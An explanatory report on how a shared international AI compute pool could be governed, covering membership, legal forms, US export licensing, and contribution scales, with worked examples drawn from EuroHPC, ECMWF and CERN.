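# Governance rules for a shared international AI compute pool: membership, contributions, allocation, voting and disputes

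## What a shared compute pool is and who has proposed one

A shared compute pool is computing capacity for artificial intelligence (AI) that several states pay for jointly and use under common rules. "Compute" means the processing capacity used to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from specialised chips, known as accelerators or GPUs, which operators install by the thousand in data centres and connect so that they can work on one task.

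The usual unit of account is the GPU-hour, which is one accelerator running for one hour. A chip that never stopped would supply 8,760 GPU-hours a year. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) lists the German supercomputer JUPITER with 24,000 GPUs, so the machine could supply at most about 210 million GPU-hours a year. Actual supply is always lower, because operators stop machines for repairs and jobs leave gaps between them. Members of a pool divide access time, the part of a machine's running time that each of them may use. If, for illustration, JUPITER ran for 90 per cent of the year and one state held a tenth of the access time, that state could use about 19 million GPU-hours. A single training run on 10,000 chips for thirty days would use 7.2 million of them.

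No worldwide AI compute pool exists, and nobody has written a settled set of rules for one. But European states already share supercomputers, and have had to work out who may join, who pays, how to divide computing time and who makes decisions.

### Why states want to share

Arguments for sharing compute usually start from the claim that the United States and China together hold about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity. GZERO Media, a news outlet on international politics, printed this figure without a source in its report on the UN debates of September 2026. It goes back to Epoch AI, a research group whose public dataset of large AI clusters put about three-quarters of total performance in the United States and 15 per cent in China as of May 2025. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), who built the dataset, estimate in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that it captures only 10 to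 20 per cent of existing capacity, although they think the split between countries is broadly representative. They also warn that a machine's location does not determine who uses it, since companies rent out a lot of capacity remotely.

A newer estimate, in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* (October 2026), is lower, with 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 ending up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, or 82 per cent together. The difference between 90 and 82 per cent does not show that concentration has fallen, because the newer estimate tracks chips through customs records while the older one lists known clusters. Other countries have a small share under either estimate. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts the EU below 5 per cent. Companies hold most American compute. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft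 and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world total at the end of 2025.

The second reason is cost. xAI's Colossus, the leading AI supercomputer in March 2025, had 200,000 chips and about $7 billion worth of hardware, and Pilz and colleagues found that the price of the leading system had been doubling every year. Abecassis and colleagues explain that countries can split the cost of training a model, because it is the same whether one country uses the model or twenty. Each country still bears its own cost of running the model, which rises with the number of users.

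They project that the leading cluster will cost $20.6 billion in 2028. That looks low, because they start from the $3 billion of hardware behind xAI's Grok 3 model and multiply by 1.9 a year. The same growth from the $7 billion for the whole of xAI's Colossus cluster gives about $48 billion. A programme would also cost far more than one cluster. Anton Leicht, a Carnegie fellow who wants middle powers to build frontier models together, told the podcaster Tom Reed that a group of allied democracies would need about $500 billion over four years. For comparison, Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that the biggest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on compute clusters in 2026 alone.

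Governments also fear being cut off from AI models, and in June 2026 the US showed that this could happen. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026) recounts that the US government told Anthropic to end all foreign access to its Mythos and Fable models, less than two weeks after the company had extended Mythos to institutions in fifteen partner countries. The US government also barred OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6 publicly. It later lifted both restrictions, but other governments had seen how quickly it could impose them.

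Whether a pool is the right answer to these problems is disputed. Leicht and Ball (2026) argue in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers can best compete by adapting frontier AI to their own governments and economies, though Leicht apparently thinks it is also worth working out what a pool would cost. Winter-Levy argues that the answer depends on how fast the frontier moves and how far the best systems stay ahead of cheap alternatives. A pool aimed at the frontier is a costly mistake if free models stay close behind, but one of the few ways out of dependence if they do not.

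### Three forms of pool

The word "pool" covers three quite different arrangements, and each creates its own need for rules.

States can buy one machine together and own it jointly. They have to agree where to put it, who holds title to it and what the host state owes the others, since the host can in practice switch it off. They need separate payment schedules for the purchase and the running costs. They also need to settle in advance who pays for a replacement, and who gets what when a member leaves or the pool closes.

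Or each state can keep its own machines, link them, and promise the others a slice of time. This is cheap to start because nobody has to build anything, and there is little to divide if the pool closes. The hard part is managing the promises. An hour on a five-year-old chip is worth much less than an hour on a new one, so the members need an exchange rate. Someone other than the owner has to check that the promised hours were delivered, and the members need a rule for weeks when an owner wants its whole machine back.

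Abecassis and colleagues point to Franco-British work on federated learning, in which each centre trains on its own data and contributes to a common model without handing the data over. They concede that the network also has a technical limit, because chips concentrated in one place still perform somewhat better.

The last option is a fund that buys time from commercial providers. It needs no host and can be wound up mostly by letting contracts lapse. It does need rules on which suppliers qualify, how long contracts run, who covers price increases, and how the fund allocates the hours it buys. It also needs a plan in case a supplier's government forbids the sale. Abecassis and colleagues would accept renting as a start, but they expect it to create substantial vulnerabilities over time because a foreign provider could tamper with a model or cut off access in a crisis.

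Real schemes mix these. The blueprint combines some rented time at the start with a few core facilities and distributed national capacity. Every version needs a formula for dividing access time and a way to check actual use against it.

### How compute differs from a collider or a telescope

Most people who propose a compute pool cite CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, as a precedent. The comparison is useful but misleading in some respects.

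The biggest difference is that GPU-hours are used up. When a collider runs, thousands of physicists can analyse the same collisions. Telescope time is scarcer, since the instrument points at one patch of sky at a time, but observatories commonly archive the images for later study. An hour of compute given to a Dutch drug-discovery project is unavailable to a Portuguese one, and an hour that nobody uses is lost to everyone. But if the members use their hours to train a single common model, they can all have the result, and the pool behaves much more like a laboratory. Much of the argument over allocation rules therefore depends on whether members want hours or a shared product.

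Compute also divides easily, down to one chip for one hour, but dividing it fairly can leave every member with too little to do what it joined for. If JUPITER's 24,000 GPUs were split equally among the EU's 27 member states, each would get fewer than 900, while Colossus had 200,000 working together in early 2025.

A pool's computers lose their value within a few years, whereas CERN switched on its Large Hadron Collider in 2008 and plans to use it until about 2040. Operators replace AI chips and servers every three to six years, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. They cite an estimate from the investment firm New Street Research that this equipment loses about seven times as much value each year as its operators spend on electricity. An illustrative €1 billion cluster with a five-year life would lose roughly €550,000 in value a day, whether or not anyone used it. Pilz and colleagues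 found that the performance of the leading systems has doubled every nine months. If that pace held, a pool that opened with the best machine in the world would have one sixteenth of the leader's performance three years later.

Slow decisions therefore cost more here than they did for physicists. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a year's delay costs a typical 100-megawatt American data centre about $550 million, or some 5.5 per cent of its lifetime value. They compare OpenAI's Stargate site in Texas with the European Commission's planned "gigafactories", very large AI data centres with public backing. In June 2025, the Texan site received its first chips and the Commission received 76 expressions of interest in the gigafactories. By December, the Texan site was running about 100,000 chips, while the Commission was still preparing its formal call for proposals.

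A compute pool also differs from CERN in its uses. CERN's convention excludes work for military requirements and obliges the organisation to publish its results. The same GPU-hours can train a protein model, a commercial chatbot or a tool for breaking into networks, and proponents of pooling want several of these uses at once. Abecassis and colleagues, for example, list stronger military capabilities and cheap model access for domestic firms among the benefits to members. A pool with those aims has to keep secrets, including from some of its funders.

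Finally, a handful of companies supply the hardware. Nvidia accounts for over 60 per cent of the world's AI compute, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that their plan assumes continued access to hardware sold largely by American companies. So a pool's most important outside relationship may be with a US government that has no seat in it and no reason to follow its rules.

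### What exists already

The largest working example is the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), through which the EU and participating states buy supercomputers and divide access time according to their financial contributions. EuroHPC is now equipping the network for AI. In *Europe’s AI Revolution Runs on Public Infrastructure*, Kapoor (2026) counts 19 "AI Factories", publicly supported computing sites attached to the supercomputers, and puts expected European investment in the machines and the factories at about €10 billion between 2021 and 2027.

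The EU's AI gigafactories are the next step up. The call opened in July 2026 for up to seven sites and €30 billion. Stan (2026) reported in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid* that the EU had firmly committed about €1 billion of that. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) describes the public money as guaranteed demand for predominantly commercial sites, which makes the scheme closer to a purchasing fund than to a jointly owned machine.

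The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) is an older and simpler example. This intergovernmental body runs its own supercomputers, makes a forecast that all its members use, and divides part of the machine time among them by formula. It is the most useful precedent for an AI pool because members get both a shared product and their own hours from the same computers, though weather forecasting raises few of the same worries about secrecy.

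ICAIN, the International Computation and AI Network, is a small example of a pool that links national machines. Switzerland launched it at Davos in January 2024, and its partners include Swiss and Finnish supercomputing centres. It aims to provide computing time and expertise to researchers who lack them, particularly in Africa. It relies more on voluntary cooperation than on binding obligations.

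### What people have proposed

The most prominent call for a shared pool came from Emmanuel Macron at the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026. Interfax's *Макрон предостерег от монополии США и Китая на ИИ* reports that he wanted a coalition of countries unwilling to become vassals of the United States or China to combine their existing computing capacity and investment, build an open-source frontier model and use it together. GZERO Media names India, Brazil, Canada and the Gulf states among those he invited. Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports that he said in the same speech that every region should develop its own computing power and language models. Countries could do both, but not with the same chips, and the press accounts mention no budget, site or division of computing time that would show which had priority.

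The most detailed case for a partnership is the November 2025 blueprint by Abecassis and colleagues, which has 29 signatories and a lead drafter at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. It is a feasibility memo and leaves most rules to the founding members. Its calculations assume five European gigafactories with at least 100,000 chips each by 2027, but the European Commission's vice-president for digital policy, Henna Virkkunen, now expects the first large one to be ready for launch in December 2027, as Diário de Notícias' *Comissão "lamenta" atraso nas "gigafábricas" de IA, mas entende* reports.

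A closely related proposal is the "Airbus for AI", which an October 2025 commentary in the Taipei Times describes as an international public-private laboratory that would train open base models for national laboratories, universities and firms to build on. Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, has proposed founding an international AI project by treaty. A "Gavi for AI" would borrow from the vaccine alliance that since 2000 has pooled donors' money to buy vaccines for poorer countries. A compute fund of this kind would mostly give computing hours to states other than those that pay for it, a problem that none of the rich-country proposals has.

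"CERN for AI" is the most popular label in Europe but the least informative, because people use it for different proposals. A report of that name by the think tank International Center for Future Generations recommends concentrating Europe's scattered money, infrastructure and research. Italy's Democratic Party backs a public research centre, and its innovation lead, Stefania Bonaldi, mentions €700 million to €1 billion a year at first in Il Riformista's *CERN per l'IA, Bonaldi*. Even the upper figure would buy only about a fifth of the leading cluster that the Oxford-led blueprint projects for 2026. Kettmaier (2026), in *Il CERN dell'intelligenza artificiale non è un centro di ricerca*, uses the label for a founding act for Europe that settles who owns and governs its infrastructure. One institution could not fit all these proposals, since a research centre on the CERN model publishes its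 findings, while a partnership racing American laboratories would, as the blueprint acknowledges, depend on trade secrets. Two governments could therefore both endorse a "CERN for AI" and disagree about its whole statute. Adding to the confusion, CERN itself has agreed to build a large physics model with the French company Mistral under RAISE, an EU pledging scheme described in The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research*.

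No pool has been created since September, and no state appears to have publicly taken up Macron's offer with money or machines. In October, Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) reported that 20 countries and the EU had called for measures to control frontier models, and that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, wanted coalitions of like-minded countries to build AI as well as govern it. At the Paris summit that ended on 3 December, Mistral and the Dutch chip-machine maker ASML promised to develop European computing capacity, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026), but that is an industrial venture that states would not run.

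Lupa.cz's *Sliby vs. realita* reports that the gigafactory deadline has moved from 12 November to 3 December and then to 4 February 2027. Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists that the largest projects were still due on 3 December. Both accounts could be right if only the smaller sites got the extra time, though the Czech report doesn't distinguish between larger and smaller sites. Virkkunen said member states had asked for the delay because they still had to find their share of the money and get it through their parliaments.

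Anyone recruiting members beyond Europe would also face two rival blocs, the American-led Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organisation that China promotes. Kazakhstan joined both in the summer of 2026. According to the US State Department, quoted in Business Standard's *As US and China form AI blocs, countries increasingly torn between them*, no country can be a trusted partner in Pax Silica while substantively engaging in initiatives with a competing vision. It is unknown whether Washington would consider a middle-power compute pool such an initiative, and the pool would be buying its chips from American companies.

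## Who may join and who may use the machines

Bodies that already share computers have separate rules for joining and for using the machines. A member is usually a state that accepts the statutes, pays and takes part in decisions, while a user is a person or organisation that runs jobs. A scientist may have access even if her government never joined, and a pool may refuse access to some companies from its member states.

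### The legal form

Before anyone can join, the founders have to choose what kind of body to set up. Their choice affects how soon the pool can start, how firmly it binds its members, and whether it can own chips.

The traditional choice is an organisation that states establish by treaty. ECMWF's *Amended Convention Establishing the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts* (2005) gives the centre legal personality in every member state, so it can sign contracts, own buildings and computers, and go to court. ECMWF's *Convention and Protocol* also exempts it from direct taxes and makes it immune from "jurisdiction and execution", meaning that national courts can neither try it nor seize its assets. A compute pool should have both protections, since otherwise a host country could tax machines that other countries had paid for.

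Treaties take years to make and can take even longer to change. The United Kingdom signed the ECMWF convention in October 1973, according to *The European Centre for Medium-range Weather Forecasts (Immunities and Privileges) Order 1975* (1975), and the convention came into force in November 1975. The members agreed on amendments in April 2005 that took effect only in June 2010. AI chips age so fast that a pool changing its rules at that pace might have replaced its machines before a change took effect.

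The European Union has a quicker instrument, the joint undertaking, a body such as EuroHPC that the Council of the EU creates by regulation to run a research programme with states and companies. *Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2021) gives EuroHPC legal personality, the right to own property and the EU's own privileges and immunities. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), a blueprint from the Centre for Future Generations, recommends the same form for a European AI laboratory, partly because EuroHPC was running ten months after it was proposed. But the blueprint also quotes the EU's auditors, who found that EuroHPC had only 36 staff in 2023. EuroHPC could be set up in ten months because EU states had already ratified treaties that let the Council make law for them. A pool centred on India or Brazil would have no similar legal basis.

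States can also set up a company under the law of one of them. European XFEL, an X-ray laser near Hamburg, is a German limited company whose shareholders come from the participating countries. A company can register quickly and own what it buys, but it has no immunity unless the host grants it. Governments sometimes let their agencies sign instead. National weather services, such as Austria's and Belgium's, are the parties to the founding agreement of EUMETNET (2009), an economic interest grouping. This is simpler than a treaty, but a weather service's promise to pay is less reliable than a finance ministry's.

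The lightest form of agreement is a memorandum of understanding, a written statement of intent that normally creates no legal duty and no new body. ECMWF has used one for a liaison office in Brussels, but not for its supercomputers.

| Form | Time to set up | Binding force | Immunities | Can it own machines? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty organisation | Years | Binds states under international law | Yes, usually by protocol | Yes |
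| EU joint undertaking | Under a year for EuroHPC | EU law; other countries accept the statutes in writing | Those of the EU | Yes |
| Company owned by states | Weeks to months, longer if states add a treaty | Binds shareholders by contract and company law | None by default | Yes |
| Memorandum of understanding | Weeks | Normally none | None | No, each state keeps its own |

Founders can start with a provisional arrangement and replace it later. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a draft interim treaty for a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. A permanent treaty would follow by 2045 at the latest. In a compute pool, however, somebody has to buy the first chips in the meantime, and whoever owns them will be in a strong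 position when talks on the permanent arrangement begin.

### Joining EuroHPC

EuroHPC has the most detailed admission rules of any body that shares supercomputers for AI, and all the rules in this part are in force. To apply, a country must be an EU member state or be associated with Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, or the Digital Europe Programme, which funds computing infrastructure. The 2021 regulation listed the EU itself, its 27 member states, Iceland and Norway as members, along with Montenegro, North Macedonia, Switzerland and Turkey on condition that they were associated. The United Kingdom joined later through association. Canada could apparently apply too, since it paid €99.3 million to join Horizon Europe. A country outside the EU without an association cannot apply, even if it has many chips to offer.

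A country applying to join EuroHPC writes to the Governing Board, on which the European Commission and the participating states sit. The country must contribute money and accept in writing the statutes and every other provision on how EuroHPC works. It also explains why it wants to join and how its national supercomputing strategy or, since January 2026, its quantum technology strategy fits EuroHPC's objectives. Applicants to EuroHPC therefore accept the existing rules, whereas ECMWF's council sets conditions for each new member.

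The Board then assesses the applicant's "relevance and the potential added value" to EuroHPC's mission. The statutes don't define added value or set a passing score or a deadline for an answer. The Board can ask for clarification before it accepts or rejects an application, and no application succeeds without the Commission's vote. A rejected country would find it hard to show that the Board had misapplied the test. ECMWF has no such test but requires every member to agree. The European Southern Observatory also requires unanimity, according to Ireland's Department of Foreign Affairs' *ITS No. 14 of 2018* (2018). A pool that wanted neither a national veto nor a vague standard could list what counts as added value, such as chips, cheap power, data or skilled staff, and require the Board to give reasons.

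Companies can have a weaker kind of membership. The 2021 statutes name two private members, the industry associations ETP4HPC (supercomputing) and DAIRO (data and AI). Any legal entity that is based in an EU country and supports research and innovation can apply if it helps with the financing. The private members' chairs attend and speak at Board meetings but do not vote. Private members have influence mainly by appointing up to six of the twelve people in the group that advises on research priorities. The Commission can ask the Board to end a private member's membership if it considers a change in that member's composition a security risk.

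Eligible countries that have not joined can be observers. Each may send a delegate, who receives the documents and may take part in discussion unless the Board decides otherwise, but has no vote. This lets a hesitant government learn how the body works without joining.

The rules for users are looser than those for members. Anyone who lives or has an establishment in a member state or an associated country can apply for the EU's share of access time, even if that country is not in EuroHPC. In justified cases, the Board can also admit international organisations and users from any other country. Companies may buy time for commercial work at market prices, up to a fifth of the EU's share. The states that host a machine divide the remaining time among themselves, so a user's chances also depend on whether their government helped pay for a machine.

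EuroHPC's permitted uses have changed as well. Its 2021 regulation said that use should "focus on civilian applications". The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) dropped those words and added security needs to the purposes that EuroHPC's systems should serve. A government that joined to help its universities now belongs to a body with a somewhat different remit, and an AI pool's remit could easily change in the same way. Founders concerned about this could put permitted uses in the part of the statutes that is hardest to amend.

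### Tiers of membership

ECMWF shares its forecasts far more widely than its computers. ECMWF's *Member States* lists 23 member states, which can use the supercomputers, and 12 co-operating states, which cannot. Co-operating states also pay into the budget, on a scale based on national income, and get real-time forecasts, basic computing facilities and access to the data archive. The convention lets ECMWF offer computing capacity through co-operation agreements only to public agencies of its member states.

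Outside both tiers, ECMWF has agreements with the weather services of the United States, China and Australia, among others. It gives free data to all members of the World Meteorological Organization, according to ECMWF's *Serving meteorology*. An early-warning network for countries in Africa and Asia has received ECMWF forecasts since 2012, according to RIMES's *European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecast (ECMWF)*. Sharing this widely is easier with weather than it would be with AI, because a forecast is out of date within weeks and nobody can turn it into a weapon. A trained model stays useful for much longer, and whoever holds its weights (the numbers that make it work) can copy and adapt it.

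With that problem in mind, Petropoulos and colleagues propose two tiers of membership. Full members would vote and have access to the most sensitive models. Partial members would pay substantially less and take part only in lower-security work, such as basic research and cloud-based products. Both would have to meet criteria that might include democracy and the rule of law, with a stricter standard for full members. The founders would be the EU and European Economic Area countries plus the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. They chose the last three for their money and their AI hubs in London, Zurich and Toronto, and because early members from outside the EU would show that the admission rules work. Each later applicant would have a "champion", an existing member that handles the talks before everyone votes, as in the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement, a trade pact that includes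 Singapore.

Under their rules, a firm from a full member could lose access because of worrying ties to a government the members do not trust, while a university or business from a non-member country could join particular programmes under strict security.

Forethought starts from control of the chip supply. Its founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the semiconductor industry. Forethought leaves Taiwan, which makes most of the chips, off the founding list so that China is more likely to join later. Companies and other governments could buy equity, but companies would get no vote. Countries that stayed out but agreed not to train frontier models would count as "in good standing" and receive cheap, restricted access to the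 project's AI, a promise that nobody would use AI against their sovereignty, and a share of 10 per cent of the equity.

That last benefit would be small for most countries. Half of the 10 per cent would be split equally among countries and half by population. If about 190 countries qualified, one with 1 per cent of the world's people would hold less than 0.08 per cent of the project, far below the 1 per cent that Forethought requires for a board seat.

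Nobody appears to have published a plan for an AI pool that poorer countries could join as full members on reduced terms. A "Gavi for AI" would give these countries computing hours, and ICAIN already tries to do so, but neither makes them co-owners of a machine.

### A small club or a broad one

The main argument for starting with a small group is speed. Forethought expects a small group to agree faster, and cites Intelsat, the satellite organisation founded in the 1960s, as an example. ECMWF's records suggest that adding members later need not hold up the founders. Its council approved Iceland in February 2011 and Croatia that September. Iceland joined within four months, but Croatia did not join until January 2016. Montenegro, approved in December 2020, is still listed as a co-operating state. Since the council had already approved all three, the delays probably came from the candidates'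 own procedures, and ECMWF kept operating in the meantime. A larger membership does slow decisions that need everyone's consent, but that is as much a reason to change the voting rules as to limit membership.

Security is a better argument for a small club. Forethought accepts that more participants make it harder to keep model weights secret, and one careless member could compromise the whole pool. Petropoulos and colleagues would keep partial members away from sensitive work. That helps only if the pool can tell in advance which work will be sensitive, and AI developers often discover what a model can do only after training it. Keeping countries out also gives them a reason to steal the technology or to race. Forethought would offer benefits to non-members partly to discourage this.

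Forethought concedes that its list of founding members is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population. It defends the list as perhaps the only feasible way to get any international control over AGI, since a UN-led project would be more legitimate but harder to achieve and could deadlock in the Security Council. That defence depends on US membership. A pool of middle powers would have less reason to be so exclusive, and its claim to offer an alternative to American and Chinese dominance would look weak if it excluded the countries with the least compute.

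Advocates of a small club can answer that outsiders need the benefits, not membership. ECMWF shows that this can work for decades. But its agreements with outsiders often have end dates, such as June 2027 for Brazil's space research institute and January 2029 for China's weather service. Outsiders also have no vote on what the centre does with its computers. In an AI pool, they would have no vote on which languages a common model learns. A small club whose founding document reserves a fixed amount of computing time for outsiders would probably get most of the speed of a small membership and some of the legitimacy of a large one.

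### Europe's security conditions

EuroHPC's rules for the gigafactories, in force since January 2026, show how a pool can screen outside companies and users. A private consortium will build and run each site, and its members must come from participating states, specified associated countries, or other countries that do not threaten the security and defence interests of the EU and its member states. The organisation representing the consortium must be headquartered in the EU and under European control.

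A non-EU country can sign a cooperation agreement that sets out whether its companies may join a consortium and whether they may use the machines. Restrictions do not, in principle, apply to organisations from countries that have signed one. Companies from elsewhere may still qualify if they meet security requirements in EuroHPC's work programme. The same conditions apply to non-EU users and suppliers. Each site will have a public governance body made up of the Commission and the states that fund the site. The consortium needs this body's approval before it signs an access deal with a foreign entity that might raise security concerns.

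Applying one standard to investors, suppliers and users prevents a company that the EU refused as an investor from renting the machine instead. It also requires the American companies that sell most AI chips to pass a European security test, while the US government applies its own test to Europe's users.

### What an American licence would do to a pool

Since 19 November 2026 the United States has required licences for advanced chips in data centres anywhere in the world that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule, issued by the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), covers companies whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia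 or Iran. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure for comparing chips, which is about 750 Nvidia H100 chips according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

The rule adds up capacity across "linked data centres" that share resources or workloads, so a network of national machines could cross the threshold even if no single centre did. It also applies to chips already in place if the operator later starts to serve a restricted company. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the rule covers training models for restricted users, and that operators already serving such users above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Jones Day describes the restricted users as "entities", while other summaries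 use "companies". That difference could decide whether the rule applies to a pool whose main users are universities and ministries.

An illustrative pool of five states buys 20,000 H100-class chips. State E is under a US arms embargo, pays a tenth of the cost and expects a tenth of the access time for its companies, equivalent to 2,000 chips running all year. That is more than two and a half times the threshold. The rule applies to chips for any data centre that will provide such access, so the pool would need a licence for all 20,000 chips, not only E's 2,000. The whole purchase, including the other four states' share, would therefore depend on Washington's view of E.

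The pool could instead cap E's companies at 750 chips at a time. E would then get less than 4 per cent of the machine for a tenth of the cost, and could no longer do large training runs. A run that takes 30 days on 10,000 chips would take 400 days on 750. The cap would also have to cover companies in the other four states with a parent in E, because the rule is based on ownership, not location. EuroHPC's ordinary user rules depend on where a user lives or has an establishment, so a Chinese firm's German subsidiary could qualify for European computing time and still count towards the American threshold.

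The pool could also try to get around this by giving E no computing time and sharing only the finished model. On Jones Day's reading, that could need a licence too if the pool used enough capacity to train a model for E. It is unclear how the licensing rules would apply if the pool published the model's weights for anyone to download, as Macron's open-source plan implies it would.

BIS would review a licence application from the pool individually, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). BIS's January 2026 terms for selling chips to China suggest what conditions it might set. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) reports that the buyer there has to vet its own customers and keep barred users from reaching the chips remotely. A pool under similar terms would have to collect ownership data on users in every member state.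 Even without a licence, BIS expects chip exporters to keep records of a foreign data centre's customer checks, so some of that information would probably reach American suppliers. Members would have to agree to this in advance, and some of their privacy laws might not allow it.

If E joined after the machine was running, the operator would need authorisation before giving E's companies more compute than the threshold. If it went ahead without authorisation, the United States could restrict its future chip purchases, and a pool has to buy new chips every few years. Legal immunity would be little help, because the United States could restrict those sales without suing the pool.

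Countries outside the embargoed group face a milder problem. The November rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, with an exception for some American companies. Researchers in Brazil, one of the countries Macron invited, could use a pool's machines in France without crossing the Chinese-access threshold, but the pool would need a licence to put a machine in Brazil. The American rules therefore make some members better candidates to host machines than others.

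These rules may not last. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise that supplying computing capacity fell outside its controls, and that it had asked Congress for a new law on remote access, which leaves some doubt about its authority to act without one. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027. Its lists of favoured countries have also changed quickly. A January 2025 rule exempted 18 partners from chip licences, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), and only ten of the EU's 27 member states were among them. BIS never enforced that rule and has now withdrawn it, but it would have let only some of EuroHPC's members buy chips freely.

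A pool's statutes would therefore work better if they referred to the export licences in force instead of naming unwelcome countries. They also need to specify who bears the loss when a licence condition cuts a member's access time. In the example, E would keep paying for 2,000 chips while using 750. The pool could lower E's contribution and sell the spare time to the others, or hold E to its promise because E knew the risk when it joined. The first option is fairer to E, but the other four would have to find the money at short notice.

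## How contributions are set and valued

### What members pay for

The members of a pool have to agree on which costs to count before they can divide them. EuroHPC uses the "total cost of ownership", a term from the Council of the European Union's 2021 regulation. It covers the purchase price of a supercomputer plus the cost of running and maintaining it until EuroHPC sells it, scraps it or transfers it to the host. For an AI machine, that includes the chips, the network between them, power, cooling and staff.

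Petropoulos and colleagues estimate that their proposed European laboratory would need €30–35 billion over three years, about €25 billion of it for data centres. They expect AI chips to last four years on average, so the members would have to fund replacements soon after the first budget ran out. They suggest long commitments like those at CERN, whose members sign up for at least seven years.

A pool that buys its chips all at once also has to replace them at about the same time, so its costs vary widely from year to year. An illustrative pool buys chips for €2.4 billion every four years and spends €400 million a year on rented buildings, power and staff. That averages €1 billion a year, but the pool needs €2.8 billion in the first year and only €400 million in each of the next three. If its members paid €1 billion every year, it would be €1.8 billion short in the first year and have to borrow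 the money or lease the chips. Governments that budget year by year would probably still prefer equal payments. Lenders would want proof that no member could leave before the fourth year.

### Equal shares

Suppose this pool has five members with national incomes, in billions of euros, of 5,000 (A), 2,500 (B), 1,500 (C), 700 (D) and 300 (E). None of them is under an embargo, unlike state E in the export-licence example. Their incomes total €10,000 billion, so the yearly cost of €1 billion is 0.01 per cent of that.

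The simplest scale divides the cost equally among the members, so each pays €200 million. That is 0.004 per cent of A's national income and 0.067 per cent of E's, a share 16.7 times as large. This favours A, and E would probably stay out. If E refused to pay more than 0.01 per cent of its income, or €30 million, an equal-share pool of five could raise only €150 million a year. Equal shares work better for a small fixed charge, such as for a secretariat, or among countries of similar size.

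### National income

Under an income scale, each member pays the total cost multiplied by its share of the group's income. A then pays €500 million, B €250 million, C €150 million, D €70 million and E €30 million, which is 0.01 per cent of each member's income.

ECMWF and CERN both use scales based on national income to set members' contributions. Under ECMWF's *Financial Regulations* (2026), the scale is based on gross national income over the last three years for which there are statistics. The figures come from Eurostat if it has them, otherwise from the World Bank, and if neither has them, from the OECD. This fixed order prevents a member from picking the lowest figure. Each scale lasts three years.

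CERN draws up a new scale of contributions every year. The scale in CERN's *2011 Budget* (2010) used net national income, which deducts the wear and tear on a country's buildings and machines, and exchange rates from July to October 2010. According to CERN's *Member States' Contributions*, Estonia pays 0.17 per cent of the total (CHF 2.1 million) in 2026 and Austria pays 2.1 per cent (CHF 26.1 million).

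ECMWF's members know their shares well in advance, but a country that goes into recession keeps paying a share based on its better years. Exchange rates can also change what a member pays in its own currency, because ECMWF contributions are paid in sterling, the host country's currency. If D's currency lost a fifth of its value against the pool's, D's bill would rise by a quarter in its own money.

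The choice of income measure also affects contributions. Ireland's gross domestic product includes large profits that American technology companies book there, while its gross national income excludes much of them.

Small countries gain most from an income scale, especially if the pool trains a shared model. E could then pay €30 million to use the same model that costs A €500 million. The scale's main weakness is that it makes the pool depend on its richest member. The 2024 edition of CERN's *Member States' Contributions* shows Germany paying 21.1 per cent and France 13.4 per cent, together more than a third of the total.

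CERN wants to build a larger collider, the Future Circular Collider, at an estimated cost of about €16 billion. In 2024 Germany's research ministry said publicly that it could not afford its expected contribution of €4–5 billion. Three other members then said they were undecided, according to Research Professional News' *After Germany lambasts plan from Europe's nuclear research organisation*. In the illustrative pool, A pays half the cost, so the others could hardly go on without it.

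### Ceilings

Large payers often ask for a ceiling on their share. The United Nations limits any country to 22 per cent of its regular budget. If the five members capped every share at 30 per cent, A's share would fall from 50 to 30 and the others would have to cover the missing 20 points. Dividing those points by income would raise B from 25 to 35 per cent, above the ceiling, so B also stops at 30. That leaves 40 per cent for C, D and E, who would have paid 25 per cent between them, so each of their shares rises by a factor of 1.6. The final shares, from A to E, are 30, 30, 24, 11.2 and 4.8 per cent.

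A now pays 0.006 per cent of its income, B pays 0.012 per cent, and C, D and E each pay 0.016 per cent. The ceiling saves A €200 million a year, which the other members, including the poorest, pay instead. But it also makes the pool less dependent on A, which may benefit them.

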